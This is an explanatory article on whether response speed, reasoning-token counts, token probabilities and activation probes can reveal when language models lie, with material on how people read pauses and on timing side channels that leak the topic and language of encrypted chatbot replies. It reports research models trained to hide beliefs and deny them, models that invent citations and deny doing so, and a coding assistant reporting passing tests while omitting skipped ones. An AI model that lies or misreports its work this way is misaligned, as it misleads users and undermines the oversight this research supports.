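# Response speed, token confidence and other runtime signals of deception in language models

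## How a model produces a reply and how a lie detector is judged

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of it. These models sometimes state things that their own behaviour shows they treat as false. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of dishonesty in how a model generates a reply, including its speed, its hidden reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to words and the numbers it computes internally. A slow reply alone does not show that a model was hiding something, because the model may have worked at length on a hard problem or the server may have been busy, and the user sees the same delay in either case.

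### From prompt to screen

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to produce the next token.

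Many current models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. In Anthropic's example, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462, then 462 by the remainder 147, then 147 by the remainder 21, which goes in exactly. It then tells the user that the answer is 21. According to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, the user would wait three seconds for 300 tokens and five minutes for 30,000. The amount of reasoning also depends on an effort setting that an application's developer chooses, so the same question can get a quick reply in one product and a slow one in another.

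The process gives off four signals:

- **Waiting time**, or latency, which splits into the time to the first token and the gaps between later tokens.
- **Reasoning tokens**, which carry information both in their text and in their sheer number.
- **Token confidence**, the probability the model assigned to a token it produced. Interfaces usually report its natural logarithm, the "log probability" or "logprob": a probability of 0.97 appears as about −0.03 and one of 0.02 as about −3.9.
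- **Activations**, from which a probe, a small classifier, can try to read off a property such as falsehood.

The loop runs the same way whether the resulting sentence is true, mistaken or a lie. No step labels the output as dishonest, so a detector has to infer dishonesty from one of the signals. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares four detectors: a second language model that judges the reasoning text, a classifier that works on token probabilities, and two probes that work on activations. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tests a signal that takes less computation, the number of reasoning tokens alone.

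### Who can see which signal

Not everyone can use all of these. Morales and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which need access to a model's internals, from black-box methods, which do not. An ordinary user can see how long the reply takes, the reply itself and, in some products, a summary of the reasoning. A developer who calls the model from a program, through an application programming interface (API), gets somewhat more. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can record everything. Only the company that runs a closed commercial model can do this, but anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. This let Cooney and colleagues test their detectors on 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

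| Signal | Ordinary user | Developer using a commercial API | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Yes | Yes, with precise timestamps | Yes |
| Reasoning text | A summary at most | A summary at most | In full |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Not normally | Yes, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes |
| Token probabilities | No | Only from some models and settings | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes |

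The middle column has changed recently because all three large American providers now report how many reasoning tokens a reply used. OpenAI includes the exact number in the usage data for each response, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar field. Google also returns a count, and in its own example a Gemini model used 886 thinking tokens on the school-level equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0.

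Developers cannot read the raw reasoning. OpenAI does not return the text. Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model, and recent Claude models leave out even that by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers receive an encrypted record with an optional summary. Anthropic counts and bills for the full reasoning, so a developer cannot get its true length by measuring the summary.

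Token probabilities have become harder to get. Google added them to the Gemini interface on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them to developers as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Later a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them when Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The developer was told that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models do not return log probabilities. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can call Claude through Anthropic's compatibility layer, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field empty.

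OpenAI provides log probabilities for some models but not others. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to drop log probabilities from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", so the only probabilities available come from replies that the model wrote without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The entry for 3 September in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log probabilities among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra. The two GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, also reject "none", so they return no probabilities either if the same rule applies to them. Outsiders therefore cannot run most tests of token confidence on the strongest commercial models, and have to work on open-weight models and hope that the results carry over.

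### Lies, fabrications, errors and misleading truths

The user who suspected that a model was "hiding something" could have meant several things, and a signal that helps detect one of them may be useless for detecting another.

A *lie* is a statement that the model makes while its behaviour or internals indicate that it believes the statement is false. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user then asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

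A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is an answer the model makes up when it doesn't know the real one. For example, a user asks when an obscure village mayor was born, and the model replies "14 March 1921" even though it has no record of the date.

An *honest error* is a falsehood that the model learned as true. For example, a model might repeat the claim that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, because many texts contain it.

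A *misleading truth* causes a false belief without stating anything false. For example, a coding assistant might report that all the tests it ran passed, but omit that it skipped the ones likely to fail. Defined as causing a false belief, deception includes both misleading truths and lies.

The wording of a reply often does not show which of these it is. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained invents academic citations on purpose and denies doing so, and its references could look just like those of a model that did not know the literature. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so the same sentence is a lie from that model and an honest answer from the other.

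The definition of a lie therefore depends on what it means for a model to believe something. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model as believing a fact on any of three grounds. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the fact reliably once researchers remove any pressure or incentive to say the opposite. Or the model may have been trained in a way that let it do well only by learning the fact. Their definition does not require intent, and it excludes misleading statements that the model believes are true. A true statement can still count as a lie if the model believes it is false. For example, a model would be lying if it wrongly believed Sydney was Australia's capital and answered "Canberra" in order to deceive.

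Cooney and colleagues do require falsehood, and they add that the model must hold the contrary belief in the same context where it speaks. They are concerned about models that researchers train to say false things. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the phrase by reflex without any belief, and a detector would have no lie to find in either case. Morales and colleagues also include speakers who say things without regard for whether they are true. Such a speaker is untruthful but, unlike a liar, doesn't have to represent the truth and suppress it.

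Because of that difference, a measure of uncertainty might catch a fabrication and miss a lie. A model with no record of the village mayor's birth date has little ground for preferring one year to another, so its probability may be spread thinly over dozens of years, with perhaps 6% on 1921 and 5% on 1924. (Entropy is the usual measure of such spread.) Whichever year comes out has low token confidence, and a second attempt would probably give a different one. By contrast, a model that answers "Canberra" whenever a user plainly asks for the capital of Australia has the relevant knowledge. If that model is instructed to deceive, it might put 95% on "Sydney" once it has settled on a falsehood.

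These percentages are invented, and the contrast may be less clear in practice. A lying model could split its probability between Sydney and Melbourne, and would then look uncertain. But the argument gives a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of honesty. Token confidence can also fail to flag honest errors, since a model may be very sure of a misconception, and misleading truths, since the model can be sure of every word.

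### How researchers score a detector

A detector usually gives each reply a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a reply is flagged as a lie. Two rates measure its performance. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of lies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute when lies are rare. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

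AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one of the three honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.65, it catches the same two lies and flags no honest replies, so balanced accuracy rises to 0.83 while the AUROC does not change.

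A detector with a high AUROC can still make a noticeable number of mistakes. On the two models that issue identical denials, the strongest probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.995, and at a working threshold it caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Errors in setting the threshold can also change the reported results substantially. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

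### When lies are rare

None of these measures gives the chance that a warning is right, which is what a user who sees one would want to know. That chance depends on how common lies are. As an example, we can run an invented detector on 100,000 replies. Its performance is close to the corrected probe's: it catches 75% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies.

| | 100 of the replies are lies | 10,000 of the replies are lies |
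|---|---|---|
| Lies correctly flagged | 75 | 7,500 |
| Honest replies wrongly flagged | 999 | 900 |
| All flags | 1,074 | 8,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 7% | about 89% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the first there are so many more honest replies than lies that the 1% of honest replies it wrongly flags far outnumber the 75% of lies it catches. If *p* is the share of replies that are lies, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A flag from this detector is more likely right than wrong only when more than about one reply in 76 is a lie. For 89% of flags to be right in the first column with the same recall, the detector could raise only nine false flags among 99,900 honest replies, a false-positive rate of roughly one in 11,000.

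Test collections seldom have as small a share of lies as the first column. Cooney and colleagues generate one honest and one lying sample for each question in their set of instructed lies, and with that even split about 99% of the invented detector's flags would be right. How often models lie in ordinary use is much less certain, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so they had to build special situations to collect examples. When lies are rare, the detector can still narrow a search. Someone checking its flags in the first column would read 1,074 replies instead of 100,000 and find 75 of the 100 lies. But a user who concluded from a single flag that the model had lied would be wrong about 13 times out of 14.

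## What people infer from a chatbot's pauses

Waiting time is the one signal that every chatbot user can observe, and people are used to interpreting it in one another. A friend who hesitates before praising a cake sounds less sincere than one who praises it at once. This inference has some basis, because people tend to take slightly longer to lie than to tell the truth. Users also look for meaning in a chatbot's pauses, but in a 2026 experiment most participants either dismissed the delay or took it as a sign of thought.

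### Why lying can slow a person down

Suppose a woman asks her husband where he was last night, and he wants to hide that he was at a casino. Her question brings the true answer to mind. He has to avoid saying it, invent another answer, such as "working late", and make sure it doesn't contradict what she already knows. If he had nothing to hide, he could just report what he remembered.

Walczyk and colleagues tested two parts of lying in 2003, deciding to lie and constructing the lie. According to Brennan and Hutchison's *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (2025), lies took reliably longer to begin than truthful answers in both of their experiments. There is also evidence that liars have to suppress the truthful answer. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Duran and colleagues in which participants moved a Nintendo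 Wii remote towards a true or a false answer. When they lied, their arms first veered towards the true answer.

Suchotzki and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 114 experiments with 3,307 participants. Each participant both lied and told the truth while a computer timed the answers. In the 90 experiments with usable average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. The gap was 49 milliseconds in tests for concealed knowledge, such as the details of a crime, and 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test, in which the colour of a question tells the participant whether to answer it truthfully or falsely.

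A gap of about a tenth of a second can still be a large effect if it is consistent from person to person. Suchotzki and colleagues measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across people. They obtained a *d* of 1.256, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

That figure is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than weak ones. When the researchers plotted each experiment's effect against its precision, they found fewer small experiments with weak effects than expected. They estimated that 23 such experiments were missing, recalculated the average with plausible results filled in, and got a *d* of 1.049. If the differences between people's lying and truthful response times follow a bell curve, this means about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie. Experiments that recorded response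 time only as a secondary measure, and so depended less on it for publication, gave almost the same figure, 1.064. None of the 114 experiments found that lying was reliably faster.

Response time is much less useful for detecting lies in ordinary conversation. The experiments in the meta-analysis averaged many answers per person, and most told participants to respond as fast as they could. Two earlier meta-analyses, by Zuckerman and colleagues in 1981 and DePaulo and colleagues in 2003, found effects of only 0.13 and 0.02 in interviews, neither statistically significant. Suchotzki and colleagues blame these small effects on crude timing with stopwatches and the small number of answers per person, but accept that their own result may not carry over to face-to-face interviews. Liars can also defeat the measure. In 17 further experiments, researchers told participants how the test worked or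 how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers, and the effect shrank to 0.128, not distinguishable from zero.

### How listeners judge a slow answer

Listeners treat slowness as a sign of insincerity. In *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2020) ran 14 experiments on this with 7,565 participants. In one, they recorded actors answering whether they had liked a friend's cake or whether they had stolen money from an employer. They then inserted silences of one to ten seconds before the answers, so that the words, tone and volume stayed the same.

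A one-second pause made no reliable difference to how sincere the 1,133 listeners found the speaker. A two-second pause lowered the rating by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale and a five-second pause by 0.83, while a ten-second pause had hardly any more effect than a five-second one. The pauses that lowered the rating were more than ten times as long as the average delay that lying adds in the laboratory.

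In another experiment, participants watched videos of a police interrogation in which the suspect denied stealing a few thousand dollars, either immediately or after about five seconds. They judged the quick suspects guilty 40% of the time and the slow ones 73% of the time. In a later experiment with the same scenario, Ziano and Wang told some participants to disregard the speed of the answer. This instruction reduced guilty verdicts against slow suspects from 75% to 60%, which was still well above the rate for quick suspects.

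These speakers were actors, so listeners could not be right or wrong about whether they were lying. Brennan and Hutchison instead filmed students telling real lies and real truths. The students answered questions such as "What is your dream car?", and a prompt before each question told them whether to lie. They also had to remember a pattern of dots, which was easy in some rounds and hard in others. In the first experiment, with 75 students, lies began 181 milliseconds later than truthful answers when the pattern was easy and 353 milliseconds later when it was hard. In the second, with 155 students and tighter control over when they saw the question, the gaps were 455 milliseconds with easy patterns and 436 with hard ones.

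Three research assistants in each experiment then watched the recordings and marked every answer as a truth or a lie. They were better at catching students who lied slowly, but they also more often falsely accused students who were slow to tell the truth. This link between speed and judgment was reliable only for the harder dot patterns in the first experiment, but for both the easier and harder ones in the second. Even where it was reliable, the link was weak, with response times accounting for between 5% and 9% of the variation in how well the assistants could tell a student's lies from truths.

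Listeners judge a delay less harshly if they can think of an innocent reason for it. Ziano and Wang described a man, John, who denies an accusation either at once or after ten seconds. When he was accused of stealing candy earlier that day, the slow denial scored 1.62 points lower for sincerity than the immediate one. When the alleged theft was ten years old, the difference was only 0.46 points and no longer statistically significant, presumably because John might have needed time to remember. Placing the crime ten years in the past reduced the difference much less when the accusation was murder, which people do not expect anyone to forget.

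### Waiting for a chatbot

A chatbot user has an innocent explanation for a pause, which is that the machine is working on the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wait itself affects what users think of a reply. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo comparing a promotion with a new job.

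The researchers built a chat window through which all participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each participant to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every reply, after which the text appeared at a fixed 25 tokens a second. The software held back the model's text until the set time had passed, so a longer wait did not mean that the model had done more work. The window showed a pulsing cursor during the wait but no label such as "thinking", so participants could interpret the delay only by its length.

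At the end, participants rated the replies on seven qualities from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Both longer delays scored reliably higher than the shortest, but barely differed from each other. Usefulness peaked at 9 seconds, averaging 6.44 compared to 6.19 at 2 seconds, which was the only statistically significant difference in usefulness between the delays. Ratings of trust, clarity, relevance, understanding and whether the replies met expectations did not change with the delay. Participants also sent about the same number of prompts at every delay.

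These effects are small. The gain in thoughtfulness was about a third of a point, and the delay accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in that rating. The result for usefulness (*p* = 0.028) is also less secure than the one for thoughtfulness (*p* = 0.007). If delay had no effect on any of seven independent ratings, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one reaching *p* < 0.05.

About 27% of participants reported noticing a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who noticed one how it had influenced them and sorted the answers into seven themes. The most common answer, from 63 people, was that the delay had made little or no difference. Another 43 took it as evidence that the AI was "thinking" or "processing". About 14% said the wait was acceptable if the answer was good. A similar share suspected a technical problem,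 mostly at the longest delay and on advice tasks. Only 7% described the wait as frustrating or disruptive.

People who cannot see inside a system tend to form simple theories about how it works, as these participants did. One who waited 20 seconds assumed the AI needed the time because it was giving so much information. Another wondered whether the internet connection had cut out. Both explanations were reasonable but wrong, because the researchers had set the delay in advance.

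None of the seven themes was about lying, censorship or evasion, but the participants were writing slogans and drafting advice for a friend, so they had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was hiding something. The text also always appeared at the same rate, so the results can't show how people interpret a chatbot that slows down in the middle of a sentence about a sensitive subject. Tan and colleagues think that the pace of the text and changes in delay from one reply to the next probably affect users too, but they didn't vary either.

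### Expectations and visible "thinking"

Earlier experiments had given mixed results, partly because users differ in what they expect. In one laboratory experiment, 202 participants asked a chatbot with pre-written dialogues to help them find a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The delay strengthened the sense of human contact in people who had never used a chatbot but weakened it in those who had. The newcomers may have expected the chatbot to reply at the pace of a person, who needs time to read and type, while the experienced users were accustomed to instant replies.

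All participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment used AI regularly, yet they rated slower replies slightly better. The two results do not directly conflict, because a reply can seem thoughtful without giving any sense of human contact. Expectations may also have shifted as more chatbots spend time reasoning before they answer. Users who have learned that the slower setting is more capable have a new reason to see a delay as a good sign.

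Instant replies can need more explanation than delayed ones. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, wrote short messages that justified the timing of a chatbot's replies and tested the best-rated one online with 194 people. The message made the chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy when it replied immediately, but had no effect when it took longer over longer answers. Perhaps users already understood why longer answers took longer.

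Many products now fill the wait with text that describes what the model is "thinking". *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied such displays with people who asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit or a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the advice appeared, some participants saw a statement about the chatbot's wish to be supportive, and others saw one about its reliance on expert knowledge. A third group saw no such text. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for every group.

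Participants described the chatbot as warm and caring after the supportive statements, and as competent and trustworthy after the expert ones. When it showed no statement, they found it less engaging and thought it had made little effort. The statements expressed good intentions, unlike the working that a reasoning model generates as it solves a problem. The statements changed people's opinion of the chatbot without giving any evidence that its advice was better.

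Designers can use this to mislead users. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan, the delay experiment's first author, told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues cite Shi's classification of deceptive designs, which includes staged hesitation, called "performative deliberation". A company that added such pauses to make its chatbot seem more thoughtful would be deceiving its users, even if the chatbot's replies were truthful.

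It is less clear whether slower responses increase trust. According to *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, people who equate a longer wait with higher quality may place undue trust in slower systems. But in the experiment itself, users rated the slower chatbot as more thoughtful without reporting more trust in its information.

### When a delay counts against the speaker

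A five-second pause made a suspect look guilty in the police interrogations, while a nine-second pause made a chatbot look thoughtful. This contrast may not be due to whether the speaker was a human or a machine, because the two experiments also differed in the task and in what participants judged. An innocent suspect needs no time to say "No, I didn't", but anyone might need time to find the gaps in a memo about two jobs. Ziano and Wang asked participants about sincerity and guilt, while Tan and colleagues asked about the quality of the work.

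*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,928 participants. Participants judged predictions, such as the future sales of a product, that supposedly came from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm, and were told whether each prediction had come quickly or after a long pause. Long pauses lowered trust in the algorithm's predictions but not in the colleague's.

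In an experiment with 486 participants, people rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones (4.85 versus 3.34 out of 7), but rated an algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate than quick ones (4.69 versus 4.91).

Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how hard people think the task is. Among participants asked about a person, 81% said that predicting sales was difficult, while 79% of those asked about an algorithm said it was easy. Both groups took a slow prediction as a sign of greater effort. That effort made a person seem diligent because the task was considered difficult, but it did not improve people's opinion of an algorithm because the task should have been easy for a computer.

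To test this explanation, the researchers told participants how difficult each prediction was. Easy predictions had nine or ten useful pieces of information to draw on, and very difficult ones had only one or two. In two experiments, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate than quick ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions to be less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no reliable difference in the other. Some of the gap between people and algorithms remained, so perceived difficulty may not be the whole explanation. These experiments had only 100 participants each, so they are weaker evidence than the larger ones.

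Users may also lose patience with a machine over time. In another experiment, 236 people rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower than the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last. Tan and colleagues collected ratings only once, after about 25 minutes of work, so they could not have seen such a change.

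People seem to interpret a pause largely by what they think the speaker needed the time for. Writing a slogan or criticising a memo plausibly takes some thought, so a delay there can improve people's impression of a chatbot. A sales forecast looks like routine calculation, so a slow algorithm seems to be having difficulty. An innocent person can deny a theft at once, so a listener may take a pause as a sign that the speaker is suppressing the truth.

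On this account, a chatbot's pause is most likely to arouse suspicion when the question is simple enough to answer immediately. For example, a user might ask a coding assistant whether it had deleted a file, and wait ten seconds for a "no". The user might take the delay as a sign that the assistant was lying, or might assume that it was checking. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Efendić and colleagues asked participants whether the machine was being honest, so their results don't show which interpretation would be more common.

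## What sets the speed of a reply and what timing leaks

A user who waits ten seconds for a coding assistant to answer "no" cannot tell what caused the delay. Security researchers can learn more from timing because they record exactly when each piece of a reply arrives and compare thousands of replies. In studies since 2024, they have inferred the topic of encrypted conversations and the language and approximate length of replies, but none of these studies tested whether timing can reveal a lie.

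### Where the time goes

*Mirage* (2026), a paper on preventing timing leaks from model servers, gives the total wait for a reply of *n* tokens as

TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITLₙ

where TTFT is the time to first token and each ITL, or inter-token latency, is the gap before one of the later tokens.

A request may first have to wait in a queue until a server has room for it. The wait depends on how many other people are using the service, so a server might start on the same question immediately in the early morning but only after several seconds in the afternoon.

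The server then processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, but a longer prompt still takes more work. The prompt includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached files, so even a three-word question can come with a very long prompt. Servers can save the results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the first token arrive sooner. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent each test question to commercial models up to 100 times and inserted random spaces into every copy so that saved results would not distort the timing.

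A reasoning model next generates its hidden reasoning, so a reply may be slow to appear even when the model is generating text quickly.

The model may also call a tool, such as a web search or a command that lists the files in a folder. It can't continue until the tool finishes and the server processes the result. Some services also run safety filters on questions or replies. McDonald and Bar Or noticed this when filters blocked some of the general questions they had taken from Quora, a question-and-answer website. If a service runs an extra check on sensitive questions, the replies to them will start later whether or not they are truthful.

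Once the answer begins, its pace depends partly on other users. A server usually generates the next token for many people's replies in a single pass through the model, which uses the hardware efficiently but slows each reply when the batch is large. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured the speed of OpenAI's GPT-4o over several days. The time per token varied more than twofold, even after they excluded extreme values, while network delay varied by only about 30%. They concluded that the servers caused more of the variation than the network did.

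Finally, the service may hold tokens back and send them in groups. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that OpenAI's models sent one token per message, Claude 3 Haiku about 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. At 50 tokens a second, groups of 55 would arrive just over a second apart, even if the model generated tokens at a steady pace.

These causes can produce very different waits for the same text. Suppose two people ask the same question and get an identical answer of 300 tokens, one from a quiet server and the other from a busy one:

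| | Quiet server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Speed after that | 50 tokens a second | 25 tokens a second |
| Time to write 300 tokens | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Total | 7 seconds | 16 seconds |

The figures are invented, but they show that a single delay reveals little. The model did the same work in both cases, and the busy server added all nine extra seconds. If the quiet server had sent a lie and the busy one a truthful answer of the same length, the lie would have arrived nine seconds sooner.

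### Why predictable text arrives faster

Even on a server with a steady load, some text arrives faster than other text. One reason is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The large model can check several tokens in one pass, which is much quicker than generating them one after another.

Suppose a user asks for the numbers from 1 to 100. The small model drafts "41, 42, 43", the large model accepts the draft, and several tokens appear almost at once. If the user asks for random numbers instead, the small model can't predict the large model's numbers. The large model then rejects the draft from the first mismatched token onward and puts its own token there, and the small model resumes drafting after it.

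The large model accepts a token from the small model with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability the large model gives the token and *q* is the probability the small model gave it, a rule set out in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026). For example, a token that the small model gave 50% always passes if the large model gives it 60%, but passes one time in five if the large model gives it 10%. The standard method chooses replacements for rejected tokens so that each possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had worked alone. Speculative decoding therefore affects how fast a reply arrives but not whether it is true.

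The effect on speed can be large. Suppose the small model drafts five tokens at a time and the large model accepts each independently with probability *a*. The large model adds one token of its own at the end of each check, so a single pass yields on average 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴ + *a*⁵ tokens. That is about 4.7 tokens for predictable text with an *a* of 0.9, and about 2 for less predictable text with an *a* of 0.5. In tests reported in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026), small models' first choice for the next token matched the large model's roughly 70% of the time or more.

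In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found signs that OpenAI had adopted this technique or a similar one. They timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo previews of November 2023 and January 2024 were about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the official release of April 2024 was twice as fast.

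A change of rhythm mid-reply can have a similar cause. When Carlini and Nasr asked an OpenAI model for the first 50 numbers in order, it started at about the same pace as when they asked for 50 random numbers. At about the 50th token, the ordered list switched to a repeated pattern of a pause followed by two very fast tokens. Carlini and Nasr took this as a sign that the server had changed how it generated text. A similar change partway through an answer on a sensitive subject does not necessarily mean the model is being evasive, since this one occurred while the model was only listing numbers.

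Predictable text isn't necessarily true. The check compares the two models' probabilities for each token, as *Judge Decoding* (2025) describes, and doesn't test whether the text is true. The false claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon may be common in both models' training data. If so, the small model would draft it, the large one would accept it, and it would appear quickly. The true birth date of an obscure village mayor would probably take longer, because the small model couldn't guess it. A stock denial such as "I don't have access to that information" is easy to draft whether it is honest or not.

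Disagreement between the two models may still help detect errors. *SFAD* (2026) proposes training the small model to stay faithful to the material it is given, and treating a conflict with the large model as a warning of a hallucination. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* estimates the large model's uncertainty from how unlikely each token was under the small model. But both methods use the models' probabilities, and a chatbot's user sees only the pace of the text, where the effect of disagreement is mixed with everything else that affects speed.

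The speedup from speculative decoding also depends on how busy the server is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against the technique when a server handles 64 or more requests at once, because the extra work of drafting and checking then outweighs the time saved. It gives the same advice for replies of fewer than 20 tokens. A provider that followed this advice would deliver predictable text faster at quiet times than at busy ones, and wouldn't use the technique for a one-word reply such as "no".

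### What observers have inferred from encrypted replies

Chatbots usually send their text over an encrypted connection, which hides the words but not the size or timing of each packet. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record both. Security researchers call this kind of unintended leak a side channel, or a timing side channel if the information comes from how long something takes. To study these leaks, they record a model's replies to known kinds of prompts, train a classifier to tell the kinds apart, and test it on new replies.

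Carlini and Nasr tested whether timing reveals a conversation's topic in five open-source systems that used speculative decoding or related techniques. They simulated conversations in which a user wanted either medical advice or help with programming. After ten messages, a classifier could identify the topic from timing between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the system. After a single message on ChatGPT's website, where the classifier used packet sizes as well as timing, it was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. In both tests, the classifier only had to choose between two topics, which is much easier than identifying the subject of an arbitrary conversation.

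The classifiers also depended on the provider's servers staying the same. Carlini and Nasr trained some on one day and tested them over the following month. The classifiers' accuracy stayed high on Claude 3 models but gradually declined on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, they worked well for about a month and then suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

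Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie studied how well the total time a reply takes reveals the number of tokens in it. The correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987 for four models running on a local machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, which they reached through OpenAI's API. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in time that goes with length, which was at least 97% for the local models and about 14% for GPT-4o. They suspected that network congestion, other users' requests and techniques such as speculative decoding accounted for much of the difference. A user of a commercial chatbot is in a position more like the GPT-4o case, where length explains little of the waiting time.

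**Language.** Models split some languages into more tokens than others, so a translation into Korean can take about twice as many tokens as one into another language. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie ran three translation models on a rented server in Oregon and sent them requests from Ohio. They used the response times and the sizes of the encrypted texts to identify the target language, with an average accuracy of 76% to 83% depending on the model. They identified Chinese and Russian every time, but identified Spanish only 52% to 68% of the time because it is easy to confuse with related languages.

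These results depended on favourable conditions. The server handled one request at a time, and each guess drew on 50 translations into the same language. With only one translation, accuracy for one of the models was 48%, even when the researchers knew the exact number of tokens. On ChatGPT's website, Carlini and Nasr's classifier identified which of ten languages a story was in 49% of the time with GPT-4 and 48% with GPT-4o, compared with 10% for guessing.

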